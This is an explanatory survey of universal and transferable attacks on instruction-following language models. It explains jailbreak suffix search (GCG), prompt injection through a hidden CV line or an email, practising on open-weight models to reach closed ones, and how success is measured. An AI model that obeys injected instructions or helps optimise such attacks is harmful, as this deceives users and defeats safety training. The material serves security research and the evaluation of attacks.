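# Universal attacks on instruction-following language models: what carries over between tasks and between models

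## What makes an attack universal, and what it means for one to transfer

A universal attack on a language model is an input that gets the model to break its rules on many different tasks, with little or no change between them. An attack transfers when somebody develops it on one model and it works on another. The two properties often occur together, and writers on AI security sometimes use one word for both, but an attack can have either without the other. Researchers first encountered both in programs that label photographs. They have become a practical concern for language models because companies now let these models handle email, code and payments, and because anyone can download a model and develop attacks on it.

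Knowing how a language model learns to follow instructions, and to refuse some of them, helps explain what such an attack must overcome.

### How developers train a model to follow instructions and to refuse

In pre-training, the developer adjusts a language model's parameters on a very large amount of text so that it gives a high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model with only this training continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

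*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned such a predictor, GPT-3, into an instruction-following model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked several answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team used these rankings to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The team then used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of even a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

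The new models could also follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, although the training data held very few of either. Training on some tens of thousands of prompts had taught them to follow instructions in general. Attackers exploit the same generality that makes these models commercially valuable. The details of the training recipe have since changed. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, still uses reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, but it takes an existing open reward model instead of paying people to label new answers.

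Developers train refusal in with more of the same material. In the simplest version they fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, mixed with harmless requests paired with proper answers. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful request and $y_r$ a refusal, $x_b$ is a benign request and $y_a$ an answer, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the model gives the wanted response a high probability. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between safety and usefulness. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) trained its experimental models on 16,000 benign prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. The formula doesn't define harm, so the model has to learn from the examples which features of a request call for a refusal. The examples cover a tiny part of what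 people can type.

The learned boundary can therefore fall in odd places. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training. It fully answered a question about the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question was phrased like an engineering exercise, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same information. For GPT-5, OpenAI based the safety training on whether the answer is safe rather than on whether the question seems harmful. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward for a response is $r = h \cdot s$, where $h$ scores its helpfulness and $s$ its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1, so a clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. In a controlled comparison, this change improved safety on ambiguous requests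 and left it about the same on openly malicious ones. It is a better training target, but the model still learns it from a finite set of prompts, and an attacker can search outside that set.

### Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user who writes an input that gets a model to do something its safety training should make it refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker may never use the system, and instead leaves instructions in something the model will read on a user's behalf. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses software that has a model score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does so. This can happen because the model receives the recruiter's instruction and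 the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens. It predicts what comes next from the whole sequence, and nothing in its design marks one part as instructions and another as data.

People confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection; Willison (2024) complained of seeing "prompt injection" used to mean jailbreaking. A jailbreak has to get past refusal training, while an injection may only need the model to treat a stranger's text as an instruction. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which an injected message makes an email assistant mark a notice about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the date. No model would refuse to mark an email as read if the user asked, and the action is harmful here only because a stranger asked for it. An attack that works everywhere as a jailbreak may therefore be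 useless as an injection, and vice versa.

### Two questions in one word

An attack that has worked once may also work for other behaviours or on other models. A behaviour is one specific forbidden outcome, which studies of agents tend to call a "scenario". NIST (2025), the US standards institute's taxonomy of attacks, calls an attack universal if it affects models on a range of separate queries, and transferable if it affects models beyond the one on which the attacker found it.

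An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. An attacker develops three attacks on model X, then tests each one for four behaviours on X and two other models, Y and Z. Each cell lists the models on which the attack succeeded.

| | Phishing email | Forged reference | Malware | Defamatory article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | X | X | X | X |
| Attack B | X, Y, Z | none | none | none |
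| Attack C | X | Y | Z | X |

Attack A is universal on X but does not transfer. Attack B works only for phishing emails, though it transfers to both other models. A fully universal and fully transferable attack would have all three letters in all four cells.

Attack C's author could truthfully claim that it broke all three models and covered all four behaviours, which sounds better than A or B. Yet someone using it on Y gets only a single forged reference. A pooled success rate doesn't help either, since the three attacks succeed in 4, 3 and 4 of their twelve cells. To tell them apart, one has to count how many behaviours each attack covers on a given model, and then how many models it breaks for a given behaviour.

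### Where the ideas came from

The word "universal" entered this field through images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, worked on image classifiers, networks that assign a label such as "balloon" to a photograph. It was already known that one could change a picture by an amount too small to notice and make the network mislabel it, but each picture needed its own change. They looked for one pattern $v$ that could be added to almost any picture. It had to be faint, with a size of at most $\xi$, and it had to satisfy

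$$P_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \geq 1 - \delta$$

which says that for a picture $x$ drawn at random from natural images, the label $\hat{k}$ changes with probability at least $1-\delta$. Universality is thus a matter of degree from the start. A later survey, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), remarks that the term really ought to carry its parameters with it, and also that the name refers to transfer across images "as opposed to models".

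The 2016 experiments also tested transfer between models. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a pattern for each of six networks and tried it on the other five. Patterns that worked on more images on their own network did not always transfer better. The pattern made for VGG-F changed the labels of 93.7% of test images on that network, but only 42.1% on VGG-16 and on VGG-19. The pattern made for VGG-19 changed 77.8% on its own network and at least 53.6% on every other. Transfer between two networks also depended on the direction. The pattern made for VGG-16 changed 56.5% of labels on GoogLeNet, while the one made for GoogLeNet changed 39.2% on VGG-16.

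Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, carried the idea over to text. They searched for a short sequence of tokens, a trigger, that would cause a chosen output when placed in front of any input. With $t$ for the input, $t_{adv}$ for the trigger, $f$ for the model and $\tilde{y}$ for the output the attacker wants, the search solves

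$$\arg\min_{t_{adv}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim \mathcal{T}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\tilde{y}, f(t_{adv}; t))\big]$$

The trigger is universal because the objective averages over inputs. It has no term for any model other than $f$, so when a trigger also worked on a model left out of the search, the researchers had not optimized for that transfer.

How well triggers transferred between models varied a great deal. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, single trigger words found with access to two models cut accuracy on one class of examples from about 90% to nearly zero, and accuracy fell just as far on a third model that wasn't used in the search. In a reading test, triggers were designed to force a fixed answer to every question of one type. The trigger for "why" questions succeeded 31.6% of the time on the model used to build it and 49.7% on another model that encodes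 words differently. The trigger for "who" questions, built in the same way on the same model, succeeded 48.3% of the time there but only 4.2% on the other model. Transfer between two models can therefore depend on the trigger, even when the source, target and method are the same.

These were narrow systems, and the attacker only had to make them output a wrong label or a canned phrase. A jailbreak has to get a usable answer to a forbidden request, which is harder to achieve and much harder to score.

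### The same string, the same template or the same strategy

Reusing an attack on images means reusing the same pattern of pixels, but reusing an attack in text can mean reusing a string, a template or a strategy. For example, an attacker might pose as the legal department of the company that runs the chatbot. He reuses a string if he pastes the same notice, word for word, in front of every request. He reuses a template if he keeps the notice but leaves a slot in it for each new request. He reuses a strategy if he keeps only the idea of claimed authority and expresses it as a notice in one case and as minutes of a meeting in the next. Dziemian and colleagues point out that two attacks that share a strategy can look quite different.

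Calling a string universal is logically different from calling a strategy universal. A universal string is one text that works for every behaviour. A universal strategy is usually one where, for every behaviour, some text written along those lines works. Ten behaviours may therefore have fallen to ten different texts, none of which works twice. Conversely, a string's success everywhere doesn't show that the strategy is the reason it works. If one notice from the legal department succeeds everywhere, the strategy has one very good instance, but perhaps the notice worked because of its odd formatting and the claimed authority mattered little. Only tests with differently worded notices could settle that.

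When an attacker rewrites an attack that worked on one model until it works on another, the strategy has transferred. We don't know whether the original text would also transfer unless someone tries it unchanged on the second model.

A defender's options depend on whether the attack is a string, a template or a strategy. A filter can block a known string, and a looser filter can catch many fillings of a known template. Neither is much use against a strategy. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. The type of attack also determines who can use it. Using a string takes no skill, and Wallace and colleagues considered universal triggers dangerous partly because whoever discovers one can share it for anyone to use. A strategy requires a person or program to write each new version.

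The literature on language models has attached the word "universal" to at least three different things.

- A single suffix for many requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, searched by machine for one string that a user could append, unchanged, to any harmful request. This is the closest relative of the image patterns, and the title keeps the two properties apart.
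- A cluster of nearly identical attacks. Dziemian and colleagues, sorting the successful entries to a public competition, counted a group of texts as universal if its members differed only slightly and the group covered at least three scenarios. The sameness is roughly that of a template. Their definition also speaks of attacks that work across models, so here the two questions do run together.
- A method that survives a long series of questions on one system. People who test the safeguards of a deployed product call this a universal jailbreak. It says nothing about other models, and what stays the same is a procedure, which need not be a fixed text.

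A suffix that works for most requests is universal in the first sense, but it could still fail the safeguard testers' standard if it stops working partway through their questions. A method that meets their standard may not work against any other product.

### Why transfer matters to the defender of a closed model

Outsiders can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. Without the model's parameters, they cannot run the kind of search that Wallace and colleagues ran, which uses gradients to decide which token to change next. They can still use trial and error, but each attempt costs money and leaves a record with the developer. David C recommends that operators log and watch for failed attempts, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack through attempts the operator can see.

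Transfer removes much of this protection. An attacker can download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and practise on it in private for as long as he likes. The closed model's developer may see only the finished attack. NIST likewise concludes that the transfer of universal triggers makes open-weight models a feasible route to attacking closed systems. The closed model's developer cannot control which models others release, or recall them afterwards. If the attack is also universal, one success in private gives access to a range of behaviours.

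Transfer is not automatic. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) define a transfer attack as one that an adversary optimises on surrogate models and then uses successfully on a target. They find that transfer depends heavily on where the attack enters the model. Text attacks can transfer because every model reads the same text. Attacks that directly alter a model's internal numbers mostly did not transfer, even between language models whose internal vectors had the same length, since two networks can respond to text in similar ways while arranging their internal numbers differently. Text attacks can fail to transfer too. Gupta and colleagues also built text suffixes on pairs of models that handle both images and language, then tried each suffix on 14 others. A single suffix could succeed every time on one of those models and never on another.

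## How universality and transfer are measured

An attack can look universal because its author tested it on the very requests he used to develop it. It can look transferable because the target would have answered those requests anyway. To rule out such mistakes, a study has to keep the development of an attack apart from the test of it. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, offer a notation for this. They describe a jailbreaking method as a function that takes a source model $L_0$, a set of harmful requests $D_0$ and a judge $J_0$, and returns a set of transformations, each of which turns a plain request into an attack:

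$$\mathcal{T}: (L_0, D_0, J_0) \mapsto \{\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K\}$$

The tester then applies the transformations to a set of requests $D$, sends the results to a target model $L$, and has a judge $J$ score the answers. The tester measures universality by using new requests in $D$, and transfer by using a new model $L$. If the tester changes both at once and the attack fails, the tester can't tell which change caused the failure.

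### Testing on behaviours the attacker did not use

Suppose an attacker adjusts one text until it works for 18 of 20 behaviours, then tries it unchanged on 30 others and succeeds on 9. The 90% success rate on the first set overstates how well the text generalises, because the attacker kept wording that happened to suit those 20 behaviours. The 30% rate on the second set is a better estimate of how likely the text is to work on a new behaviour.

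Many published success rates come from experiments that don't test whether an attack works on more than one request. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined one such experiment, in which Huang and colleagues ran GCG, the suffix search of Zou and colleagues, for 500 steps on each request separately. No suffix had to work for a second request.

The held-out behaviours must also differ from the ones used in development. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in AdvBench, a widely used collection. If a tester splits the list at random, near-copies of the development requests end up in the test. Holding out a whole category would be stricter, for example by developing attacks on requests about fraud and testing them on requests about violence.

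Finally, the model must refuse the same requests when there is no attack. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a benchmark of 160 supposedly forbidden requests, some of which only asked about things like adult dating apps. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the 160 succeeded exactly as written. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) therefore reports each attack's success rate alongside the rate of unsafe answers to the same requests without the attack. This comparison can make an attack look much less effective. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 AdvBench requests. On one of the models, Vicuna-7B, GCG scored 34% with a judge that looks for useful answers, but the requests scored 24% without any attack.

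### Rerunning attacks on every model

To measure transfer, researchers collect attacks that have succeeded on some source model and rerun each one, unchanged, on every target. Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks from their competition for each pair of model and behaviour, 2,679 in all. They ran these on the 13 models in the competition and on two others that no participant had attacked. The results fill a matrix with a row for each source and a column for each target. The cell for source $s$ and target $t$ holds

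$$M_{s,t} = \frac{\text{number of attacks from } s \text{ that succeed on } t}{\text{number of attacks from } s \text{ tried on } t}$$

On the diagonal, source and target are the same model, so these cells show how often an attack works again on the model where it first succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues found that many attacks failed the second time. Selection by luck could explain a good part of this. If participants make 1,000 attempts that each have a 5% chance of working, about 50 will work and enter the collection as successful attacks, but only about 5% of those will succeed on a rerun.

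Every other cell in a row therefore has to be read against the diagonal. Here is a matrix with invented numbers:

| Attacks developed on | Rerun on X | Rerun on Y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 30% |
| Y | 45% | 90% |

Attacks built on model X succeed 50% of the time on X and 30% on Y, so they keep three fifths of their success when moved to the other model. Attacks built on Y succeed 90% of the time on Y and 45% on X, so they keep only half, even though their raw transfer rate is higher. Without the diagonal of the transfer table, which shows how often attacks succeed on the model they were built on, a reader would blame the change of model for failures that also occur on the original model.

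Even a complete matrix has limits. It starts from attacks that have worked at least once, so its rates are far higher than those of fresh attempts, and the two are not comparable. The row labels can also mislead, because participants in the competition could see a strategy work on one model and adapt it for another. The row then carries the second model's name, although the idea came from the first. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the apparent transfer. They reran each attack only for its own behaviour, so their matrix does not measure universality, which they studied separately by grouping similar texts.

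### One try or many

A model usually picks each token at random from the likely ones, so the same attack can fail now and succeed a minute later. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, took ten answers to every attack for this reason. A judge gave each answer a score between 0 (safe or irrelevant) and 1 (harmful and fully helpful). With $p$ for the original request, $\tilde{p}$ for the attack built from it and $r_1, \dots, r_{10}$ for the answers, they summarized the scores in two ways:

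$$\mu(\tilde{p}) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{Judge}(p, r_j) \qquad\qquad \delta(\tilde{p}) = \max_{j}\, \text{Judge}(p, r_j)$$

They call the mean $\mu$ the strength of the attack and the maximum $\delta$ its success. An attack counts as successful on a target if $\delta$ reaches 0.5.

These two numbers can differ greatly. If an attack works on 20% of tries and the tries are independent, all ten tries fail with probability $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$, so at least one succeeds 89% of the time. One study could correctly report 20% and another 89% for the same attack on the same model. The difference is misleading when a study allows ten tries on the source model but only one on the target, because the attack then seems much less effective on the target even if the two models are equally vulnerable.

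An average over behaviours also hides how an attack's successes are spread across them, which matters for universality. If attack A always works on two behaviours out of ten and never on the rest, while attack B works on 20% of tries for all ten, both average 20% on a single try. After ten tries per behaviour, A has still worked on only two behaviours, while B has worked at least once on about nine. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two Llama 2 models when they varied the temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. The average success of a single try stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of working instead of practically none.

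An attack can score higher just because it gets more tries. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, a method that only varies the sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%, but the sampling method kept the best of 392 answers per request, while GCG got a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B a set of plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about as many tries, though with a slightly different judge. Nguyen and colleagues got no successes from Llama 2 when they asked 50 plain requests once each. When they asked each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, half of the requests succeeded according to the judge that looks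 for useful answers.

The appropriate summary depends on the attacker. Someone who can retry freely cares about the maximum, while someone attacking a closed model cares more about the first few tries, because each failure leaves a record with the developer. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a report on an earlier public competition, gives success rates after 1, 10 and 100 queries, so readers can choose the number of queries that fits their case.

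### How the mix of sources moves a pooled rate

Suppose researchers take 400 attacks that succeeded on a weak model and 40 that succeeded on a strong one, and try them all on a third model. Of the 400, 20 transfer (5%), and of the 40, 24 transfer (60%). Pooling the attacks gives a rate of 10% (44 of 440), while averaging the two rates with equal weights gives 32.5%. Either figure could be reported as "the transfer rate".

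Real collections are about this lopsided. The one Dziemian and colleagues used had 344 attacks from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 from Claude Opus 4.5, because few attacks on Opus had succeeded. They give each target a pooled rate over all sources, and they caution that attacks from the less robust models dominate the collection. The pooled rate also includes attacks developed on the target itself, which made up about 13% of those tried on Gemini 2.5 Pro but under 2% of those tried on Claude Opus 4.5. Leaving out these attacks, the diagonal of the transfer matrix, would allow a better comparison of the two models as targets.

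The right weighting depends on the purpose. The pooled rate describes an attack drawn at random from this collection, while equal weights describe an attack from a randomly chosen source model. Equal weights also give a small, noisy row as much influence as a large one. In the example, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points for the row with 40 attacks and 2 points for the row with 400. The true margins are wider if one person submitted many near-copies. Printing every row with its number of attacks is safest, since readers can then do their own weighting.

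### How judges mislead

The simplest judge is a program that searches the answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. But a model can fail to refuse and still give no help. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into four languages that are rare in training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate over the three models was 96.0% by phrase search, but 2.7% by a judge that checked whether the answers were of any use. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's answers and found that 31 were translations of the request back into English.

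The stricter judge followed the scoring rules of StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues designed to correct exactly this error. A language model reads the forbidden request and the answer, decides whether the answer is a refusal, and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

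StrongREJECT gives a score of 0 to a refusal and also to a willing answer with no useful content. Souly and colleagues compared several judges with human labels for 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search overstated success by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The phrase search's ranking of attack methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT.

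A judge can be more lenient than another on one attack and stricter on a different one. Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human preferences, which scored the translation attack much higher than the StrongREJECT-style judge did, but gave 0% to an attack that wraps requests in layers of fiction, where the StrongREJECT-style judge gave 37.3%. Nobody had validated the StrongREJECT-style judge in this setting, since the team ran the StrongREJECT rules on a different language model. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six common judges, warns that apparent progress from one study to the next can depend on which judge each used.

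For transfer, the most dangerous judge is one that makes different mistakes on different models. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate. If the judge recognizes a share TPR of the real successes and wrongly passes a share FPR of the failures, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and a judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's answers. On model A, the judge might recognize 76% of the successes and count 16% of the failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 46%. On model B, those figures might be 90% and 30%, which gives a measured rate of 60%. If A is the source and B the target, the attack seems to become stronger when transferred. In a real case they cite, two judges often mistook Claude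 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely for harmful compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

Repeated tries make a false alarm more likely. A judge that wrongly counts 3% of harmless answers as successful attacks will make this mistake at least once in ten harmless answers 26% of the time. A study that reports the maximum over several tries therefore needs a more accurate judge than one that reports the mean.

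Even when a model really does comply, the answer may be worse than what it could write if it had never learned to refuse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss. Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, then attacked the models and checked the answers. They define the tax as

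$$\text{JTax} = \frac{\text{BaseUtil} - \text{JailUtil}}{\text{BaseUtil}}$$

where BaseUtil is the share of questions the model gets right before anyone makes it refuse, and JailUtil is the share of right answers among those that the attack obtained. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, the tax reached 91%, which leaves about 8% of the answers correct. An attack that fills the prompt with examples of compliance cost the model little accuracy. How often an attack got past the refusal showed no clear relation to how much accuracy it cost. An attack could therefore get through on both source and target and yet give usable answers on only one of them.

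Success is easier to measure in studies of prompt injection, because a program can often check whether the forbidden action took place. In the competition of Dziemian and colleagues, one judge compared the agent's actions with the forbidden one. In most scenarios, a language model also scored the agent's final message, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user, which reintroduces some uncertainty. The organizers set the pass mark for this score at 7 out of 10 based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data.

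### What is peculiar to closed models

A tester can keep a copy of an open-weight model and repeat an experiment years later, but the developer of a closed model can change it without telling anyone. Souly and colleagues mention this as a drawback of judges that run on a provider's servers, since others may be unable to reproduce the scores after an update. Updates to a target also make transfer results harder to interpret. If an attack found in March fails on a closed target in June, it may never have transferred, or the developer may have blocked it in the meantime. Testers can reduce the problem by recording the exact version and running source and target within the same few days. They can also repeat some known attacks at the beginning and end to check whether anything has changed.

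At temperature zero, a model should choose the most likely token every time and so give the same answer to the same input. Angell and colleagues note that versions of GPT-4 gave varying answers even at this setting, so a single run is only one sample of the answers a model might give. Such a run is also weak evidence about ordinary use, where the temperature is usually higher. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on runs at temperature zero alone.

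Developers often surround a closed model with filters, separate programs that block suspicious inputs or outputs. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors that had filters on by default to switch them off, so their matrix describes the models and not the products people use. This was the right choice for finding out whether models share a weakness, but in the product a filter might stop the same attack before it reaches the model. When an attack fails with filters on, an outsider often can't tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked it, and two equally weak models may look different because only one has a filter.

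Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but developers of closed models usually don't show it in full. Outsiders then can't see whether a model recognized an attack and resisted it or just misread it. Switching reasoning on or off can also change the result. Dziemian and colleagues switched it off for most models but not all. They ran one model, Kimi K2, both ways, and 30% of the attacks succeeded with reasoning and 35% without. This setting may explain some of the difference between any two columns of their matrix.

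### What a transfer claim has to report

A sound claim might read like this, with invented figures:

- We developed 60 texts on model X, using 20 behaviours in three categories. We then sent each text, unchanged, to X and to model Y for 30 behaviours from other categories.
- We tried every combination ten times on each model, all in the same week, on named versions with reasoning on and outside filters off.
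- A single try succeeded 40% of the time on X and 25% on Y. At least one of ten tries succeeded for 70% of the combinations on X and 52% on Y.
- The plain requests, also tried ten times each, succeeded on 2% of single tries on X and 4% on Y.
- Two people who didn't know which model had written an answer checked 200 answers from each. The judge had wrongly passed 3% of the harmless answers from X and 4% of those from Y.

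If the attacks came from several sources, the claim would also need the rate and the number of attacks for each source. If the testers had reworded the texts for Y, they could claim only that the strategy transferred. Nguyen and colleagues would also include the resources the attack used (including any calls to helper models), the rule for when to stop trying, and the variation between complete repeats of the experiment.

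Few studies have the resources to do all of this. Dziemian and colleagues could run each attack only once per model, and say that several runs would have given more stable results. Other gaps take little effort to close. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often don't make clear how they computed their success rates, and that later researchers can rarely correct a faulty comparison unless the original team kept detailed logs of individual attempts.

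## Experiments with machine-optimised text

In July 2023, Zou and colleagues made the best-known claim that one text can break many models on many requests. They searched for such a text by computer, using a method they called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). Later experiments have largely confirmed that the texts GCG finds work on many requests, but the claim that they also work on other models has held up much less well.

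### How Greedy Coordinate Gradient works

A search needs a number that tells it whether a new text is better than the last one. The probability of a particular harmful answer would be a poor choice. A request has many possible harmful answers, and an answer to one request is useless as a target for the next. Zou and colleagues therefore aimed only at the opening of the answer. For each request $q_i$ they wrote an opening $y_i^\star$ that agrees to help and repeats the request, and then looked for a suffix $s$ that makes this loss small:

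$$\mathcal{L}_i(s) = -\log p\big(y_i^\star \mid q_i \Vert s\big)$$

Here $q_i \Vert s$ is the request followed by the suffix, and the loss is small when the model is likely to begin its answer with the agreeing words. The formula ignores the rest of the answer because a model that has begun to comply usually continues. The opening repeats the request because the search could otherwise produce a suffix that makes the model ignore the request and agree to tell a joke instead.

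This target helps an attack work across requests, because almost the same opening fits any of them. It probably also helps the attack transfer between models, since every chat model can begin an answer that way.

Finding the suffix is hard because a token, unlike the brightness of a pixel, can't be changed slightly. A suffix of 20 tokens allows hundreds of thousands of single-token swaps, too many to try at every step. GCG guesses which swaps are promising from the gradient, which describes how the loss responds to tiny changes in the input. The guess is rough because a swap is not a tiny change, so the program draws some of the promising swaps at random, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the best one. It then repeats the process from the new suffix.

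The approach goes back to the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues. The most similar method is AutoPrompt, which picks one position in the text and compares replacements only there, while GCG compares swaps at all positions. This difference had a large effect on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where AutoPrompt's suffix worked on 35% of new requests and GCG's on 84%. The gradients make the search computationally practical but restrict it to models whose parameters the attacker has. They contribute nothing to universality or transfer.

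Universality and transfer come from adding up losses over requests $i$ and source models $m$:

$$\min_{s} \; \sum_{m} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}_i^{(m)}(s)$$

A swap that helps with one request and hurts with the others now scores poorly, so the search favours text that works for all of them. Likewise, a swap that exploits a peculiarity of one model gains little if it raises the loss on the rest. Adding models has a practical limit, because their gradients are easy to combine only if the models split text into the same tokens. The largest run used four source models, two sizes of Vicuna and two of Guanaco. All four are variants of Meta's LLaMA, so they were less diverse than four unrelated models would have been.

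### The results of 2023

To test universality, Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 behaviours and tried it on 100 others. On Vicuna-7B it worked for all 25 and for 98% of the new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the rates were 88% and 84%. These drops of 2 and 4 points are small, though the new behaviours came from the same list, AdvBench, which contains many near-duplicates.

When the researchers optimised a separate suffix for each request on Llama-2, only 56% worked on the request they were made for. A suffix shared across requests did better, which is surprising because one would expect a tailored suffix to work at least as well. Apparently the search finds better suffixes when it optimises for many requests at once.

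The transfer test used 388 behaviours and several closed models. The middle column of the table below gives the success rate of a single suffix optimised on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models.

| Target | Plain request | Single suffix | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
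| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the ensemble column, a behaviour counts as broken if any of four suffixes works: three optimised separately, or all three joined together. An attacker therefore gets up to four tries per request, or up to 32 for PaLM 2, because the researchers checked eight answers to each prompt and needed only one to be harmful. Only the middle column supports the claim that one string is both universal and transferable. The ensemble figures are closer to the paper's headline numbers, and its running text gives yet another figure for GPT-4, 53.6%.

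Adding source models helped against some target models but not others. The attack's success rate on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% with the better of two suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone to 37.6% with the suffix that also used Guanaco. On GPT-4, it fell from 34.5% to 29.1%.

Long searches could also reduce transfer. During the four-model run, transfer to closed models rose for the first half and then fell, although the loss on the source models didn't get worse. The suffix had begun to overfit to those four models. An attacker who watches only the source models cannot detect this. Zou and colleagues picked the suffix with the lowest loss on the source models, so an earlier suffix from the same run may have transferred better than the one in their table.

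Zou et al. were cautious about the high success rates on GPT-3.5, because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers and was therefore related to the target model. They also noted that a filter in Claude's chat interface appeared to block some prompts before they reached the model.

### A test on thirteen open-weight models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested the transfer claim on 13 open-weight models. They ran GCG on 21 sources, some of them single models and others groups, and made three suffixes ("triggers") for each, 63 in all. To avoid the near-duplicates in AdvBench they worked with a curated subset of 50 requests. They replaced the search for refusal phrases with Llama-Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content, and counted only the increase over the plain request:

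$$\Delta\text{ASR} = \max\big(0,\; \text{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{without}}\big)$$

They began with the three source groups Zou and colleagues used. Triggers from two of the three groups transferred to some extent to MPT-7B-Chat, and those from the Vicuna-only groups transferred to Guanaco-7B. The average increase was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B-Chat and one version of Starling-7B.

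The models that resisted had all undergone safety training by preference optimisation, which means reinforcement learning from human rankings or a related method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. Six of the 13 models were in this group. When Meade and colleagues used those six as sources, they again found no consistent transfer, even between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2.

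That second result is weaker evidence against transfer than it looks, because a trigger that doesn't work on the model it was optimised on has no effect to transfer. Triggers optimised on Llama2-13B-Chat raised the rate of harmful answers on that same model by only 4 points on average. Of the three triggers optimised jointly on both Llama 2 models, two got no harmful answer from either. The triggers from Vicuna and Guanaco are more informative, because GCG can break those models and the triggers still failed on Llama 2, Gemma and Starling.

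GCG's results also varied widely between runs. Meade and colleagues repeated part of the 2023 experiment with the original judge and three runs per model. On Vicuna-7B, the best trigger worked on 93.3% of new requests, close to the published 98%, but the average was 75.8%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, where Zou and colleagues had reported 84%, the best trigger reached 59.7% and the average was 38.0%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Meade and colleagues also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

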